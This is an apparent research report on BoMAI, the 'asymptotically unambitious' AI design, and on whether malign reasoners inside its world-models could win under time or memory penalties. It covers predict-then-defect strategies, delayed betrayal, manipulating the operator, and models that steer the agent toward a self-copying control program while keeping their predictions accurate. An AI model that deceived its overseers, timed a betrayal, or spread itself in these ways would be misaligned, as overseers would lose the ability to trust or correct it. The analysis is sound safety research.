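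$$\log_2\frac{1{,}000{,}100}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00014 \text{ of a cell}$$

The 2020 version doesn't count states, so if the rule's calculations fit into cells that the true model already uses, the two models tie. A tie is enough to make the assumption false, and the lemma doesn't exclude a model that uses exactly as much memory as the true one. The 2021 version breaks this tie, but only by a tiny margin, and rounding memory up to whole cells could restore the tie.

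The crude model is less dangerous in one respect, because it contains too little information about the outside world to guide an elaborate plan there. It could still lead BoMAI to give the manipulative answer, at least until failed attempts counted against the rule.

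## Malign reasoners when computing time is penalized

A model containing a malign reasoner could guide an elaborate plan outside the room, unlike the crude stored-reward model. In the spring of 2019, when the prior still penalized computing time, Wei Dai and Christiano argued with Cohen in the thread under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* about whether such a model could become BoMAI's MAP model.

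### A universe as a short program

Christiano described malign reasoners in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* They evolve in a simulated universe, which could have very simple laws. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid turn on or off according to a few rules about their neighbours.

To make predictions, the program also needs an output channel, a rule that turns events in the simulated universe into a string of bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives examples for the Game of Life, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals, or whether the number of live cells is odd or even. The inhabitants can influence the predictions only if they learn to control this channel.

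This program might be shorter than an honest one, which has to describe our physics and then locate one source of data in the history of our universe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the physics takes 500 bits and locating the operator's keyboard takes 400. The malign program describes a simpler universe in 100 bits and a controllable output channel in 50. Its inhabitants choose at random which of 2²⁰⁰ possible sources of data to predict, which adds 200 bits for any particular source. The malign program's total is 350 bits, and the honest program's is 900.

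The inhabitants can work from a shorter list because they care only about data that someone is using with a prior like this one to make an important decision. Christiano calls this restriction the anthropic update. It excludes nearly every place in our universe where a camera or keyboard could be, but it wouldn't exclude BoMAI's location. The inhabitants would also have reason to target many predictors, because once they probably control one, gaining more weight in it helps them little. Christiano expected them to make predictions for essentially every universe worth influencing.

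In a 2021 exchange with Cohen, Christiano imagined a civilization that discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states reproduces all of its physics. It has simulated a vast number of other civilizations and knows that perhaps one in a million of them defines simplicity using Turing machines. The inhabitants conclude that they might exist within someone's reasoning about a universal prior, and they devote a small part of their resources to influencing it. They could even choose at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of trying, and their predictions would lose only about 7 bits of weight.

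### Which events reach the output?

Cohen objected that the inhabitants couldn't know which events in their universe affect the output. The kind of Turing machine he described has work tapes, which contain the simulated universe, and a write-only output tape. The inhabitants can study the rules for the work tapes, because those rules are their physics. But nothing written on the output tape ever affects them, so they can't learn its rules by experiment.

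His example was a machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape of random bits. The three symbols under the heads can form eight combinations, so with ten states there are 80 situations in which the machine might write to the output tape. In each one it writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing, which makes 3⁸⁰ possible output rules. Specifying one takes about 127 bits.

Suppose rule x is the real one with probability p(x), and the inhabitants act as if it were with probability q(x). A standard inequality from information theory states that

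$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)\ \le\ \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) = -H$$

where H is the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty. If all the rules are equally likely, H is about 127 bits, and the inhabitants' chance of guessing the right rule is one in 2¹²⁷, however intelligent they are. In that case, a program whose inhabitants happen to guess correctly has no advantage over one that simply specifies the output rule.

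Christiano accepted the inequality but thought it missed the relevant comparison. The honest program also needs a very specific output rule. If our physics were the Game of Life, the data might be the magnetization of a hard drive moving rapidly across the grid, and reading it would require adding many states to the machine. The inhabitants, however, can choose whichever channel is easiest to control. They could encode their predictions in their universe's highest-energy events, in star-sized clumps of matter, or in huge numbers of cameras. They could also use many channels at once and ignore output rules they have no hope of influencing.

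Cohen had also pointed out that for every rule that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally probable rule writes a 0 instead, which seemed to leave the inhabitants unable to push a prediction in either direction. Christiano replied that a wrong guess about the rule would flip every bit of the message. If the data so far are 0100 and the inhabitants want the next bit to be 1, they encode 01001. Under the opposite rule, the machine outputs 10110, which contradicts the data from the first bit, so that machine has no influence on the prediction. The uncertainty halves the inhabitants' weight, but it also halves the honest program's.

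This answers the argument from symmetry, though it doesn't show that the inhabitants' best channel is more probable than the operator's keyboard. Cohen conceded that the inhabitants aren't completely ignorant, since writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe makes the output slightly more likely to contain it. He still thought this gave them very little precise control.

The inhabitants of BoMAI's models might get more information than those of the machines in this exchange, because BoMAI's models also read its actions. If the actions affected the simulated universe, the inhabitants could compare BoMAI's answers with the questions they believed they had just sent. A sensible answer would be evidence that they had guessed the output rule correctly. However, the model would need extra instructions to show them the actions, and it would already have lost weight for any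 inaccurate observations it output before they learned the rule.

### Cutting out the inhabitants

Cohen also proposed a safer competitor. Instead of waiting for inhabitants to think of the anthropic update, a program could perform it directly, by searching possible worlds for data used in important decisions and predicting those. It would share the inhabitants' advantage over a program that has to locate the keyboard, and nobody inside it would have a reason to betray the user. Cohen estimated how many bits each approach would need:

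| Component | Estimate in bits | Range for a revised estimate (50% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine hasn't begun its output before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to make predictions for important users | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray those users later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with reasoners** | **96** | |
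| **Direct program** | **30** | 18–100 |

Cohen later reduced the estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which leaves the direct program 51 bits shorter. If that were right, the direct program would have about two quadrillion times as much weight. But these estimates are guesses about programs that nobody has written, and their ranges are wide.

Christiano thought the comparison was unfair to the reasoners. If a short program can search possible worlds for important decisions, another can search them for a signal that a civilization made to be found. The second search seemed easier, because the civilization could make whatever signal was simplest to describe. Cohen tentatively thought the lengths of the two search programs differed by at most about 8 to 15 bits.

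The estimates of 15 and 5 bits also imply that only about one in a million civilizations would decide to make predictions and betray the users. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Cohen justified the 5 bits by arguing that most civilizations trying to control their output would be trying to survive. They might believe that someone was simulating them for their accurate predictions, in which case a false prediction could end their world. Christiano replied that nobody needs to be running the simulation, since a user might only be reasoning about what the prior contains. The fear of being switched off is then less relevant, but it becomes unclear whether the inhabitants' choices are connected closely enough to the user's conclusions to give them a reason to act. Christiano considered their motivation the main uncertainty in the argument.

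*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses a different obstacle. The inhabitants have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate its predictions, but they have less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A critic of Christiano's argument doubted that this was possible, even with a speed prior. Someone replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. This makes it plausible that the inhabitants could find a shortcut, but a time penalty would still apply to the work of finding it.

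### Predicting well and then defecting

In 2019, Wei Dai pointed out that simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer seems to take exponential time. An exact model of the world might therefore be so slow that BoMAI would never collect enough data to overcome the model's computing-time penalty. The leading model could instead be an alien superintelligence that ran efficiently on an ordinary computer and predicted the operator using methods it had invented. At some point it might make BoMAI output something that hacked the operator's mind, and then take over our universe.

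Cohen replied by comparing two algorithms. Algorithm A predicts the operator. Algorithm B simulates aliens who decide to run A, runs A, and also works out when to betray the user. B is slower because it does everything A does and more, so the time penalty favours A.

Wei Dai agreed that B was slower but thought it might be much shorter. Writing A directly could take many bits, because it would have to contain every trick for predicting a human efficiently. B only has to specify aliens with a reason to invent those tricks. If β is close enough to 1 for a slow, accurate model to win within a reasonable time, the difference in speed hardly matters and the shorter program wins.

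Cohen doubted that A would be long. If an efficient approximation of quantum physics exists, he expected it to have a short mathematical description, shorter than "whatever approximation some life form in the Game of Life will probably invent". Wei Dai answered with the analogy of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that would get it to another star is probably a general intelligence with some reason to travel, which can solve each problem as it arises. A program that already contained all the solutions could be far longer.

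Cohen then suggested that the aliens' method might be simple. They know nothing in advance about the universe they are predicting, so they might sample from a speed prior, adjusted for the fact that someone is using their predictions. An honest program could do the same without the aliens. Wei Dai thought the aliens would do research instead. To predict a human operator, they would need something equivalent to our physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and they would use the best algorithm they could find, whatever its length. They would also focus on universes they could take over and that were worth taking over. Cohen replied that Wei Dai might be "more or less right", and from then on relied more on the argument about speed.

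### From n bits to N bits

Christiano expressed Wei Dai's point in terms of program length. Suppose our physics takes n bits to describe, while a fast approximation that predicts people well takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A reasoner who starts from the physics can work out the approximation by thinking, so a program containing the reasoner needs only n bits plus a description of the reasoner, rather than N bits.

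Christiano acknowledged that the speed prior also includes programs that "do science" to predict well, and that these are about as short. But he considered them potentially malign because they contain something that reasons towards goals. Cohen replied that "do science" is shorter than "do science, then betray the user", so the prior should favor the honest version. This assumes that betrayal requires an extra instruction. In Christiano's argument, betrayal follows from the reasoner's own goals, and an honest reasoner might need extra instructions to make it care about accuracy for its own sake.

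Cohen also described a way to find the fast approximation without a reasoner. Given a model that takes k steps per episode, a search could find the best approximation that takes only log k steps. The instruction to run this search is short, so the approximation's description would be only slightly longer than the original model's. Christiano objected that an exhaustive search would take far too long to have any significant weight under a speed prior, and asked for a search method that was fast, simple and not itself a goal-directed reasoner. Cohen had no complete algorithm but thought one probably existed, because many of the most useful known algorithms are short.

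Christiano later noted that he had misunderstood a detail of BoMAI's prior during this part of the discussion. The original design didn't penalize the time used to construct a model, which made the lookup table possible and would have left an exhaustive search unpenalized too. But this would also have helped malign reasoners. They could have taken as long as they liked to design a fast predictor with the betrayal built in, and the penalty would have applied only to the predictor. The argument that reasoners are slow therefore wouldn't have excluded such a model.

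Cohen put the probability that malign reasoners would dominate under this prior at about one in five. He had two reasons for not putting it higher. He still found it fairly plausible that the prior would favour a model that does one job over one that switches between jobs, a requirement of what became the No Grue assumption. He also thought Christiano's argument was weaker for an agent that plans with a single model. But he accepted that one in five was "very high" for a danger of this kind, and conceded the point.

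### How much slower is a reasoner?

If construction is penalized, Cohen's argument depends on how much slower a reasoner would be. He was 75% confident that predicting by way of life in a simulated universe would cause an "egregious slowdown". This claim was about evolved reasoners, whose computers are made of simulated matter, so the program must update a whole region of their universe for each step those computers take. He was also 97% confident that running an algorithm on a virtual machine, a program that imitates another computer, would take at least twice as long as running it directly. This applies to any reasoner that has to interpret the predictor it has designed.

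Wei Dai thought a time penalty might eliminate evolved reasoners but still leave a danger, because the leading model could be an artificial intelligence written directly into the program, with no simulated universe around it. Cohen replied that a general system is worse at any particular task than a specialized one, so an intelligence that could run any predictor would be slower than a Turing machine built to run just one.

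Christiano disagreed, because a program could let the reasoner write new code for the underlying machine and then hand control to that code. Even an ordinary bug in a simulated universe written in the programming language C might let the inhabitants execute code outside the simulation at full speed. Wei Dai realized that this wouldn't work on every machine. C, for example, has no instruction for running a string of text as quickly as a compiled C program. In BoMAI's class, each world-model is a separate Turing machine with fixed rules, so a reasoner can't add rules for its new predictor and has to interpret it.

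Wei Dai then suggested building the most frequently repeated parts of the predictor into the reasoner's machine. Cohen replied that this would use up the reasoner's advantage in length. With enough parts built in, the model would be the predictor plus instructions for betrayal, which is longer than the predictor alone. Christiano thought that building in the innermost part of a single loop would provide almost all of the speedup. Real programs often spend most of their time in a small part of their code. But some slowdown would probably remain, and whether it matters depends on how harsh the penalty is.

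For example, suppose that an honest predictor has a program of 1,000,000 bits and takes 10¹⁵ steps per episode. A reasoner has a program of 2,000 bits and takes twice as long. We can ignore free construction and compare three penalties:

| Time penalty | Cost of doubling the time | Model with more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed prior of Filan and colleagues | 1 bit | Reasoner, by 997,999 bits |
| One bit per trillion steps | 1,000 bits | Reasoner, by 997,000 bits |
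| BoMAI's penalty with β at 0.999 | About 1.4 trillion bits | Honest predictor, by about 1.4 trillion bits |

Cohen's 97% figure is therefore decisive under BoMAI's penalty if β is 0.999, but almost irrelevant under an ordinary speed prior. Even with β at 0.999, a reasoner that was slower by only one part in a trillion would take 1,000 extra steps, lose about 1.4 bits, and keep nearly all of its lead. As with memory, a harsh penalty slows learning, because both models start more than a trillion bits behind models that do almost no computation.

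Wei Dai was originally concerned about this trade-off. If β is close enough to 1 for BoMAI to learn quickly, the prior penalizes a slow reasoner only lightly. Christiano thought the only good arguments for safety applied when the prior penalized running time so heavily that a program's simplicity hardly mattered, since such a penalty would rule out reasoning altogether. He added that the necessary penalty is larger if our physics takes more computation to simulate.

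### Only the leading model counts

BoMAI has another defence that doesn't depend on speed. An agent that averages over all its models is vulnerable to any group of malign reasoners with enough combined posterior weight. Cohen thought that a group with a tenth of the weight, or even a fiftieth, could take over the world. But BoMAI plans with only the MAP model, the one with the highest posterior weight, so reasoners in different models can't pool their weight.

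Suppose an honest model has 10% of the weight, 25 models containing malign reasoners have 2% each, and the rest is spread thinly over harmless models. The malign reasoners all reach the same conclusion about when to defect. Their models together have half the weight, which is enough to make a mixture's prediction badly wrong. A MAP agent uses only the honest model, because it has more weight than any other single model.

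Christiano wasn't reassured, because if the argument about the universal prior is right, then for most possible laws of physics the simplest model that fits the data contains a reasoner. He also thought that choosing the most probable model was much like drawing one at random from the prior, because some model will be slightly shorter than the rest by chance. In the example, the honest model is a little over two bits shorter than the next shortest. If we don't know any of the 26 lengths to within ten bits, the shortest model is more likely to be one of the other 25 than the honest one.

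The MAP rule therefore helps if malign models are numerous but individually less probable than the honest one. If a malign model is the most probable, the rule gives it complete control, whereas a mixture would also take the other models into account. The rule also lets a leading model's inhabitants leave their attempt to chance with little loss of influence. In the 2021 exchange, Cohen argued that acting with a lower probability should reduce what they gain along with what they give up, just as a 1% chance of buying a pair of shoes gives you only a 1% chance of getting them. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. Reasoners with 1,000 times the honest model's weight have 99.9% of the total, and if they halve their weight they still have 99.8%. Under the MAP rule, a model that is 10 bits ahead could lose 7 of them without losing any influence.

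Cohen had not expected a single malign model to have the largest share of the posterior. He said that he and Christiano had different intuitions about this, and that he wouldn't rely on his own intuition.

### Small circuits that learn

Researchers have also asked whether penalizing computation would prevent deception in machine learning, where the training process chooses the program. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano wrote that a search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past may find a "daemon", a goal-directed agent that predicts well only because good predictors survive. He asked whether this could happen if the search always chose the smallest circuit that performed the task. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates. Since it can't reuse a gate within a single calculation, every step of computation adds to its size.

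The reason for optimism is similar to Cohen's comparison of algorithms A and B. A deceptive program has to check whether it is still in training. An honest program doesn't need this check, so the smallest circuit shouldn't contain gates for it.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can still be deceptive if it has to learn. Suppose a circuit has to solve many tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". With enough different tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that searches for a program that fits the training data and then runs it. Suppose the program it finds for one of the tasks is deceptive. Hubinger combined the tasks into a single task, in which the circuit receives one of the original tasks at random. The same circuit is still the smallest that performs well enough, so the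 smallest circuit for the combined task behaves deceptively.

The size limit applies to the whole circuit, including the gates that run the program it finds. But the search inside the circuit doesn't have to look for small or fast programs. It might look for simple ones if that takes fewer gates, and the simplest program could be a malign reasoner. A more careful search would take more gates, which the size limit discourages. Hubinger describes this as a failure to "forward" the guarantee from the circuit to the programs it finds.

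One commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would need to search. They argued that people use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write a program that does it directly, and that a direct program might be faster if someone could find it. Hubinger replied that a circuit containing every answer would have to grow with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm could stay the same size. For example, a table that stores the lowest point of every bowl-shaped function would have a hard time beating a general method for finding that point. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would fail if there were infinitely many possible inputs, but still expected good rules of thumb to be faster than a general search.

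Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The proof therefore gives no independent reason to expect deception. The argument for expecting deception depends on the assumptions that a small circuit would learn by searching and that its search would sometimes find a deceptive program.

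The same problem could arise in BoMAI, because a world-model has to predict an operator who may bring new questions to every episode. A short, fast model might learn about the operator as it runs, and this learning might produce a reasoner that was not in the original program. BoMAI's time penalty would count the reasoner's steps, but only as part of a limit on the whole model. If a more careful learning process would take more steps than the reasoner, the penalty favours the model with the reasoner.

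Several authors returned to speed priors in 2022. *Deception I ain't got time for that* proposed changing the training process to favour programs that use less computation, since deceptive programs have to spend some on planning. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* similarly held that a prior penalizing both time and complexity would probably disfavour deception. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* discussed a related hope, from a report by Christiano, Xu and a colleague on getting an AI system to answer questions honestly. A system could look up what it knows and translate it into human terms, or work out what a human would believe and report that. Imitating a human would seem to require much more computation for each answer, so a time penalty might favour the honest method. Christiano and his coauthors couldn't rule out this possibility.

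*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviewed this work and looked for ways to make a program found by an inner search inherit the speed penalty. It cautioned that researchers had defined speed priors for Turing machines and circuits, and that it wasn't clear how well these ideas applied to neural networks. BoMAI avoids this difficulty because its models are Turing machines and its penalty has an exact formula. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* accepts that deceptive models are slower but objects that a training process biased towards less computation would produce models that couldn't compete with others. A BoMAI with a harsh time penalty would have the same weakness.

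## What a memory charge costs a malign reasoner

The 2019 arguments about malign reasoners are mostly about computing time, which BoMAI's current prior doesn't penalize. Cohen and colleagues switched to penalizing memory in 2020, and there seems to be no published critique of that version or the 2021 one. Most of the analysis below is therefore this report's own. It applies the 2019 arguments to the published machine, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

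### Time adds up, but memory can be reused

Cohen's main argument was that algorithm B, in which aliens run the predictor A and plan a betrayal, takes more steps than A alone. However, B doesn't necessarily need more memory, because a machine can reuse the memory cells from one calculation for the next. If two calculations run in turn, their times add up, but they need only as much memory as the larger one, plus whatever the machine has to keep from one to the other.

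Suppose A uses 1,000 cells of the bounded tape. 900 cells describe the room and the operator, and must keep their contents from one action to the next. A uses the other 100 as scratch space to calculate the next observation and reward. B does the same calculation, then reuses the scratch space to consider whether to betray the user, and keeps five cells of notes about its plans.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
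|---|---|---|
| Steps spent predicting | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Steps spent considering betrayal | 0 | 10¹⁵ |
| **Total steps** | **10¹⁵** | **2 × 10¹⁵** |
| Cells describing the room | 900 | 900 |
| Scratch cells | 100 | 100 |
| Cells of notes | 0 | 5 |
| **Total cells** | **1,000** | **1,005** |

With β at 0.999, the 2019 time penalty for B's extra steps is about 1.4 trillion bits. The memory penalty applies to B's notes but not to those steps. At 1,007 bits per cell, the penalty calculated earlier for a true program of 1,000 bits, the penalty for the notes is 5,035 bits. If B can manage without notes, it incurs no penalty for extra cells.

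The memory penalty therefore removes the general part of Cohen's argument, that any extra work makes a rival less probable. His 97% confidence that a virtual machine at least halves a program's speed also becomes irrelevant, since speed no longer matters. A narrower argument about space survives. If considering betrayal took 400 scratch cells instead of 100, B would need 1,305 cells in total, and the penalty would apply to the extra 305. B might avoid some of this by borrowing the cells that describe the room, but only for calculations that it can reverse exactly.

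### How long a small machine can think

The only limit on a reasoner's free thinking time during an episode comes from the number of configurations, which are the possible combinations of tape contents, head position and internal state. A bounded tape with ℓ binary cells has 2 to the power ℓ possible contents, and its head can be in ℓ positions. The machine can be in any of S states, and the one accessible cell of the unbounded tape holds a 0 or a 1. The number of configurations is therefore

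$$2\,S\,\ell\,2^{\ell}$$

A machine that returns to an earlier configuration without reading a new action or random bit will loop forever and never finish the episode.

This limit is extremely high. A machine with 100 cells and 1,000 states has about 2.5 × 10³⁵ configurations, and each additional cell more than doubles that number. Going through all 2.5 × 10³⁵ at a billion steps per second would take nearly 600 million times the age of the universe.

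A small memory also doesn't confine a machine to easy problems. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* proves that some problems need only about n cells but take nearly n² steps. One is deciding whether a given program halts without using more than k cells, when the input is at least k symbols long. Ignoring constant factors, an input of a million symbols would need about a million cells and nearly a trillion steps. Most computer scientists believe some problems of this kind take far longer, but nobody has proved it.

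A reasoner with 100 scratch cells could use its unpenalized computing time to search all 40-bit plans by brute force. It could store the current plan in 40 cells and the best plan so far in another 40, and use the remaining 20 to score each plan. It would get through all of the roughly one trillion plans without needing another cell. However, it couldn't consider complicated plans that take more than 40 bits to describe or more than 20 cells of working memory to score.

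### A civilization on the unbounded tape

A reasoner can do most of its thinking between episodes, when memory use is not penalized either. A model could keep a simulated civilization on the unbounded tape. Its inhabitants could spend a thousand years designing a predictor for the next episode, then write only the predictor and its starting data on the bounded tape. The simulation would be paused during the episode. Afterwards, the inhabitants could read what the predictor had left on the bounded tape and begin again.

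A world-model reads only BoMAI's actions, so its inhabitants never see the operator's real replies and have to rely on a record of what their own predictors output. Cohen explained in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that this is enough, because the inhabitants should act as if their past outputs were largely correct, since only then does anything they do matter. The predictor can't reread its output, so it has to keep its record of the episode on the bounded tape. The true model has a similar memory requirement, because the simulated operator remembers the conversation.

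BoMAI's machine also gives the inhabitants some of the feedback that Cohen thought they would lack. They can learn how the machine's rules treat the contents of the bounded tape by comparing the tape before and after an episode. They still can't see which symbols reached the output tape.

Two other difficulties from the 2019 thread become smaller under a memory penalty. Wei Dai had suggested that a reasoner could keep improving its predictor until the gain in accuracy made up for its slowness. Cohen replied that the whole series of improvements is one prediction algorithm, which a program could run without the reasoner. That still holds, but improvements made between episodes are no longer penalized. Cohen had also argued that the aliens would be at a disadvantage if they traded accuracy for speed at a different rate from BoMAI's prior. In the memory version, BoMAI's class contains the aliens'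 program with every length of bounded tape. The aliens only have to make the best use of the tape they find, and the data and the prior select the most successful length.

The civilization might therefore need no more episode-phase memory than the true model. Suppose the true model uses 1,000 cells, and the civilization's machine has the same rules for simulating the room. In ordinary episodes, the inhabitants load the same 900 cells of data as the true model and leave the other 100 free. When they decide to betray the user, they replace 40 cells of detail about the room with instructions, such as "if BoMAI recommends this design, predict a reward of 1", so they never use more than 1,000 cells. The predictions become less accurate, but the inhabitants were going to make a false prediction in that episode anyway.

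They can also decide whether to betray the user while still on the unbounded tape, where deliberation is not penalized. They then need to include with the predictor only the instructions that depend on what happens during the episode.

### The price of carrying a program into the room

That example assumed the machine already had rules for simulating the room. If the inhabitants design their own predictor instead, they have to write its instructions on the bounded tape as data for the machine to interpret.

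This weakens Christiano's argument that a reasoner could start from n bits of physics and work out a much longer approximation of N bits. The reasoner avoids including those N bits in its program, but it then needs N cells to hold them during the episode. For instance, suppose an honest machine has a predictor built into its rules, which gives it a program of 1,000,000 bits. A civilization's program takes only 2,000 bits, but it has to load the same million-bit predictor on the tape. Both use the same number of cells for everything else. If we ignore the small effect of the extra rules on the memory count, the result depends on β:

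| β | Penalty per cell | Model with more weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | Civilization, by about 846,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | Honest predictor, by 2,000 bits |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷ | 1,007 bits | Honest predictor, by about a billion bits |

When β is at or below one half, an instruction on the tape is penalized at least as much as an instruction in the program. The proof requires a β far below this, so a civilization gains nothing by inventing a long predictor and loading it onto the tape. It could instead derive each instruction again whenever the machine needed it. The extra time would not be penalized, but the derivation would need tape cells of its own.

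Unpenalized computation between episodes also helps honest models. Christiano's objection that an exhaustive search for a good approximation would take too long no longer matters. Between episodes, a program could go through every predictor that fits on the bounded tape, calculate each one's probabilities, and load the one closest to a full simulation. The search must end because the tape can hold only finitely many predictors, each with finitely many configurations. Specifying the search takes a short instruction and doesn't require inhabitants with goals.

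Such a program would still have to describe the physics it simulates, so it might be longer than the civilization's. In the earlier example, the malign program took 350 bits and the honest one 900. If the two need equal amounts of memory, changing β has no effect on this 550-bit difference. But if the malign program needs one more cell, a penalty of 1,007 bits per cell puts the honest program ahead by 457 bits. With a penalty this large, the outcome can depend on whether the inhabitants need to bring a single extra bit of information into the episode.

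### Quantum physics in a small memory

Wei Dai expected an exact quantum simulation to take exponential time. That time no longer matters when the prior penalizes memory instead, but the simulation might also need exponential memory.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the reason to expect this. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1, so 50 qubits have 2⁵⁰ basic states, or about 10¹⁵. Describing the qubits completely takes one number, called an amplitude, for each basic state. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of observing that state.

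Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes, *Quantum Computing* (2019), explain a result of Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani, who proved that a simulation doesn't have to store all the amplitudes. It can calculate any one of them by adding up contributions from all the paths that lead to that state. Consider one qubit that starts at 0 and goes through two Hadamard gates, which are a basic quantum operation. Each gate takes a state to 0 or 1 with an amplitude of 1/√2, except that the amplitude from 1 to 1 is −1/√2. Multiplying the amplitudes along each path gives:

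| Path | Contribution | Total for the final state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/2 | |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/2 | |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | −1/2 | 0 |

The qubit is certain to end at 0, because the two paths to 1 cancel out. To calculate this, a program needs to store only the current path and a running total, and it can reuse the same cells for every path. With 50 qubits and 1,000 gates, a path takes about 50,000 bits and the running total about 1,000 more. The program would have to go through about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ paths, but BoMAI's prior doesn't penalize the time this takes.

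Scott Aaronson and Lijie Chen reduced both the memory and the time in *Complexity-Theoretic Foundations of Quantum Supremacy Experiments* (2016). Their method cuts the sequence of operations in half and goes through every state the system could be in at the midpoint. For each state, it calculates the amplitudes of the two halves by cutting them in half again in the same way. With n qubits and d layers of gates, the memory is proportional to n log d. Ignoring constant factors, the example above needs about 500 bits and 10¹⁷⁰ steps.

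Suppose the room contained a million qubits and an episode took 10¹⁵ layers of gates. Storing every amplitude would take more than 2^1,000,000 cells, but this method would need only about 50 million, for a penalty of about 50 billion bits at 1,007 bits per cell. If the simulation took 2^1,000,000 steps, the 2019 time penalty with β at 0.999 would be a number of bits with about 300,000 digits. The true model is therefore at much less of a disadvantage under a memory penalty than under a time penalty. However, a classical approximation that needed only a million cells would still start about 49 billion bits ahead of it.

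Applying these methods to BoMAI has two complications. First, the machine can't store the room's quantum state between timesteps without using an exponential number of cells, so it has to keep a description of the room at the start of the episode and every action and output since, and recalculate from the start at each timestep. It can then use random bits to choose an output with the right probability. Second, this works only if the room's starting state has a short description. The quantum methods start from a simple state such as a list of 0s and 1s, but an arbitrary entangled state of a million qubits has no short classical description. A warm, noisy room may behave like a random choice among simpler states, but the results above don't establish that it does.

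A more recent bound doesn't depend on the number of qubits. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) shows that an ordinary computer can simulate t steps of quantum computation, with a bounded chance of error, in memory proportional to t/√(log t). For 10¹⁵ steps, t/√(log t) is still about a seventh of t, so the halving method needs much less memory when there are few qubits and many steps. The paper also shows that calculating exact probabilities in much less memory, such as t to the power 0.99, would refute the Weak Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture. A model that has to get every probability exactly right may therefore be unable to save as much memory as Williams showed is possible for ordinary computations.

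### Exclusion, delay and no penalty at all

A small enough β will probably exclude a malign reasoner from the start, but only if its model needs more memory than the true model. The true model simulates the room exactly, which takes 50 million cells in the quantum example. A civilization that loads a good classical approximation might need only a million cells, and the penalty then favours its model over the true one.

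Evidence has to remove these smaller models, and they can cause harm before it does. Suppose a malign model is 550 bits ahead of an honest one. To make BoMAI give a particular answer, the malign model predicts that the answer will earn a reward of 1, with a one-in-a-million chance of 0. The operator gives 0, as the honest model predicted. The malign model loses about 20 bits, so it could do this 27 times and still be ahead. Wei Dai noted in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the eventual guarantee might be only of academic interest if a single malign episode could lead to disaster.

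Wei Dai also objected to the 2019 paper's remark that, for the agent's entire lifetime, "everything is conspiring to make the agent benign". He argued that this would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI in the meantime. Cohen agreed that it would be, but didn't think they could, because of the comparison of algorithms A and B. That comparison no longer works when computing time isn't penalized.

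Cohen and colleagues define accuracy over the entire future, so delaying the first betrayal doesn't make a model accurate. If a model is certain to make a badly false prediction in episode one million, it already fails in episode one, but it loses no weight until episode one million. Different civilizations could wait for different lengths of time, each taking the lead after the previous one had betrayed the user. If the true model's program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs can have at least that much weight. Hutter's theorem guarantees that the betrayals will eventually stop, but this limit on their number is about 10³⁰¹.

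A reasoner avoids both kinds of penalty if it fits within the true model's memory and never makes a false prediction about the actions BoMAI actually takes. Changing β then doesn't change its weight relative to a true model of the same size, and no observation counts against it. If its model is also non-benign, the Space Requirements Assumption is false.

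## Models that steer the agent while predicting correctly

A world-model can steer BoMAI by making wrong predictions only about actions BoMAI doesn't take. A commenter in the thread under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described such a model. It predicts correctly for every action the mentor might take. For the other actions, it can predict any rewards, provided that the action with the highest predicted reward really earns that much. BoMAI then takes that action and receives the predicted reward.

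### Four answers to one question

Suppose an operator wants to know how to cut a factory's electricity bill, and each episode consists of one answer and one reward. The mentor might suggest new lights or insulation for the boiler, but would never think of the other two answers below.

| Answer | Might the mentor give it? | Reward from the operator | Reward in the steering model |
|---|---|---|---|
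| Replace the lights | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Insulate the boiler | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Run the machines at night | No | 0.90 | 0 |
| Install a control program that BoMAI has written | No | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An agent recommends running the machines at night if it plans with the true model, and recommends the control program if it plans with the steering model. When it recommends the program, the operator gives 0.75. Both models predicted exactly that, so the steering model keeps whatever lead it had. Once the operator installs it, the program might copy itself to computers elsewhere, which could be why the model favoured it.

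None of BoMAI's guarantees fails here. The MAP model is accurate about BoMAI's own answers and the mentor's, and BoMAI earns more than the mentor does. BoMAI earns 0.15 less per episode than it would with the best answer, but the theorems compare it only with the mentor. Exploration doesn't help, because the two models agree about everything the mentor does. The commenter offered the model as an objection to Cohen's claim that predictions about untried actions become benign, and thought it could plausibly remain the MAP model forever.

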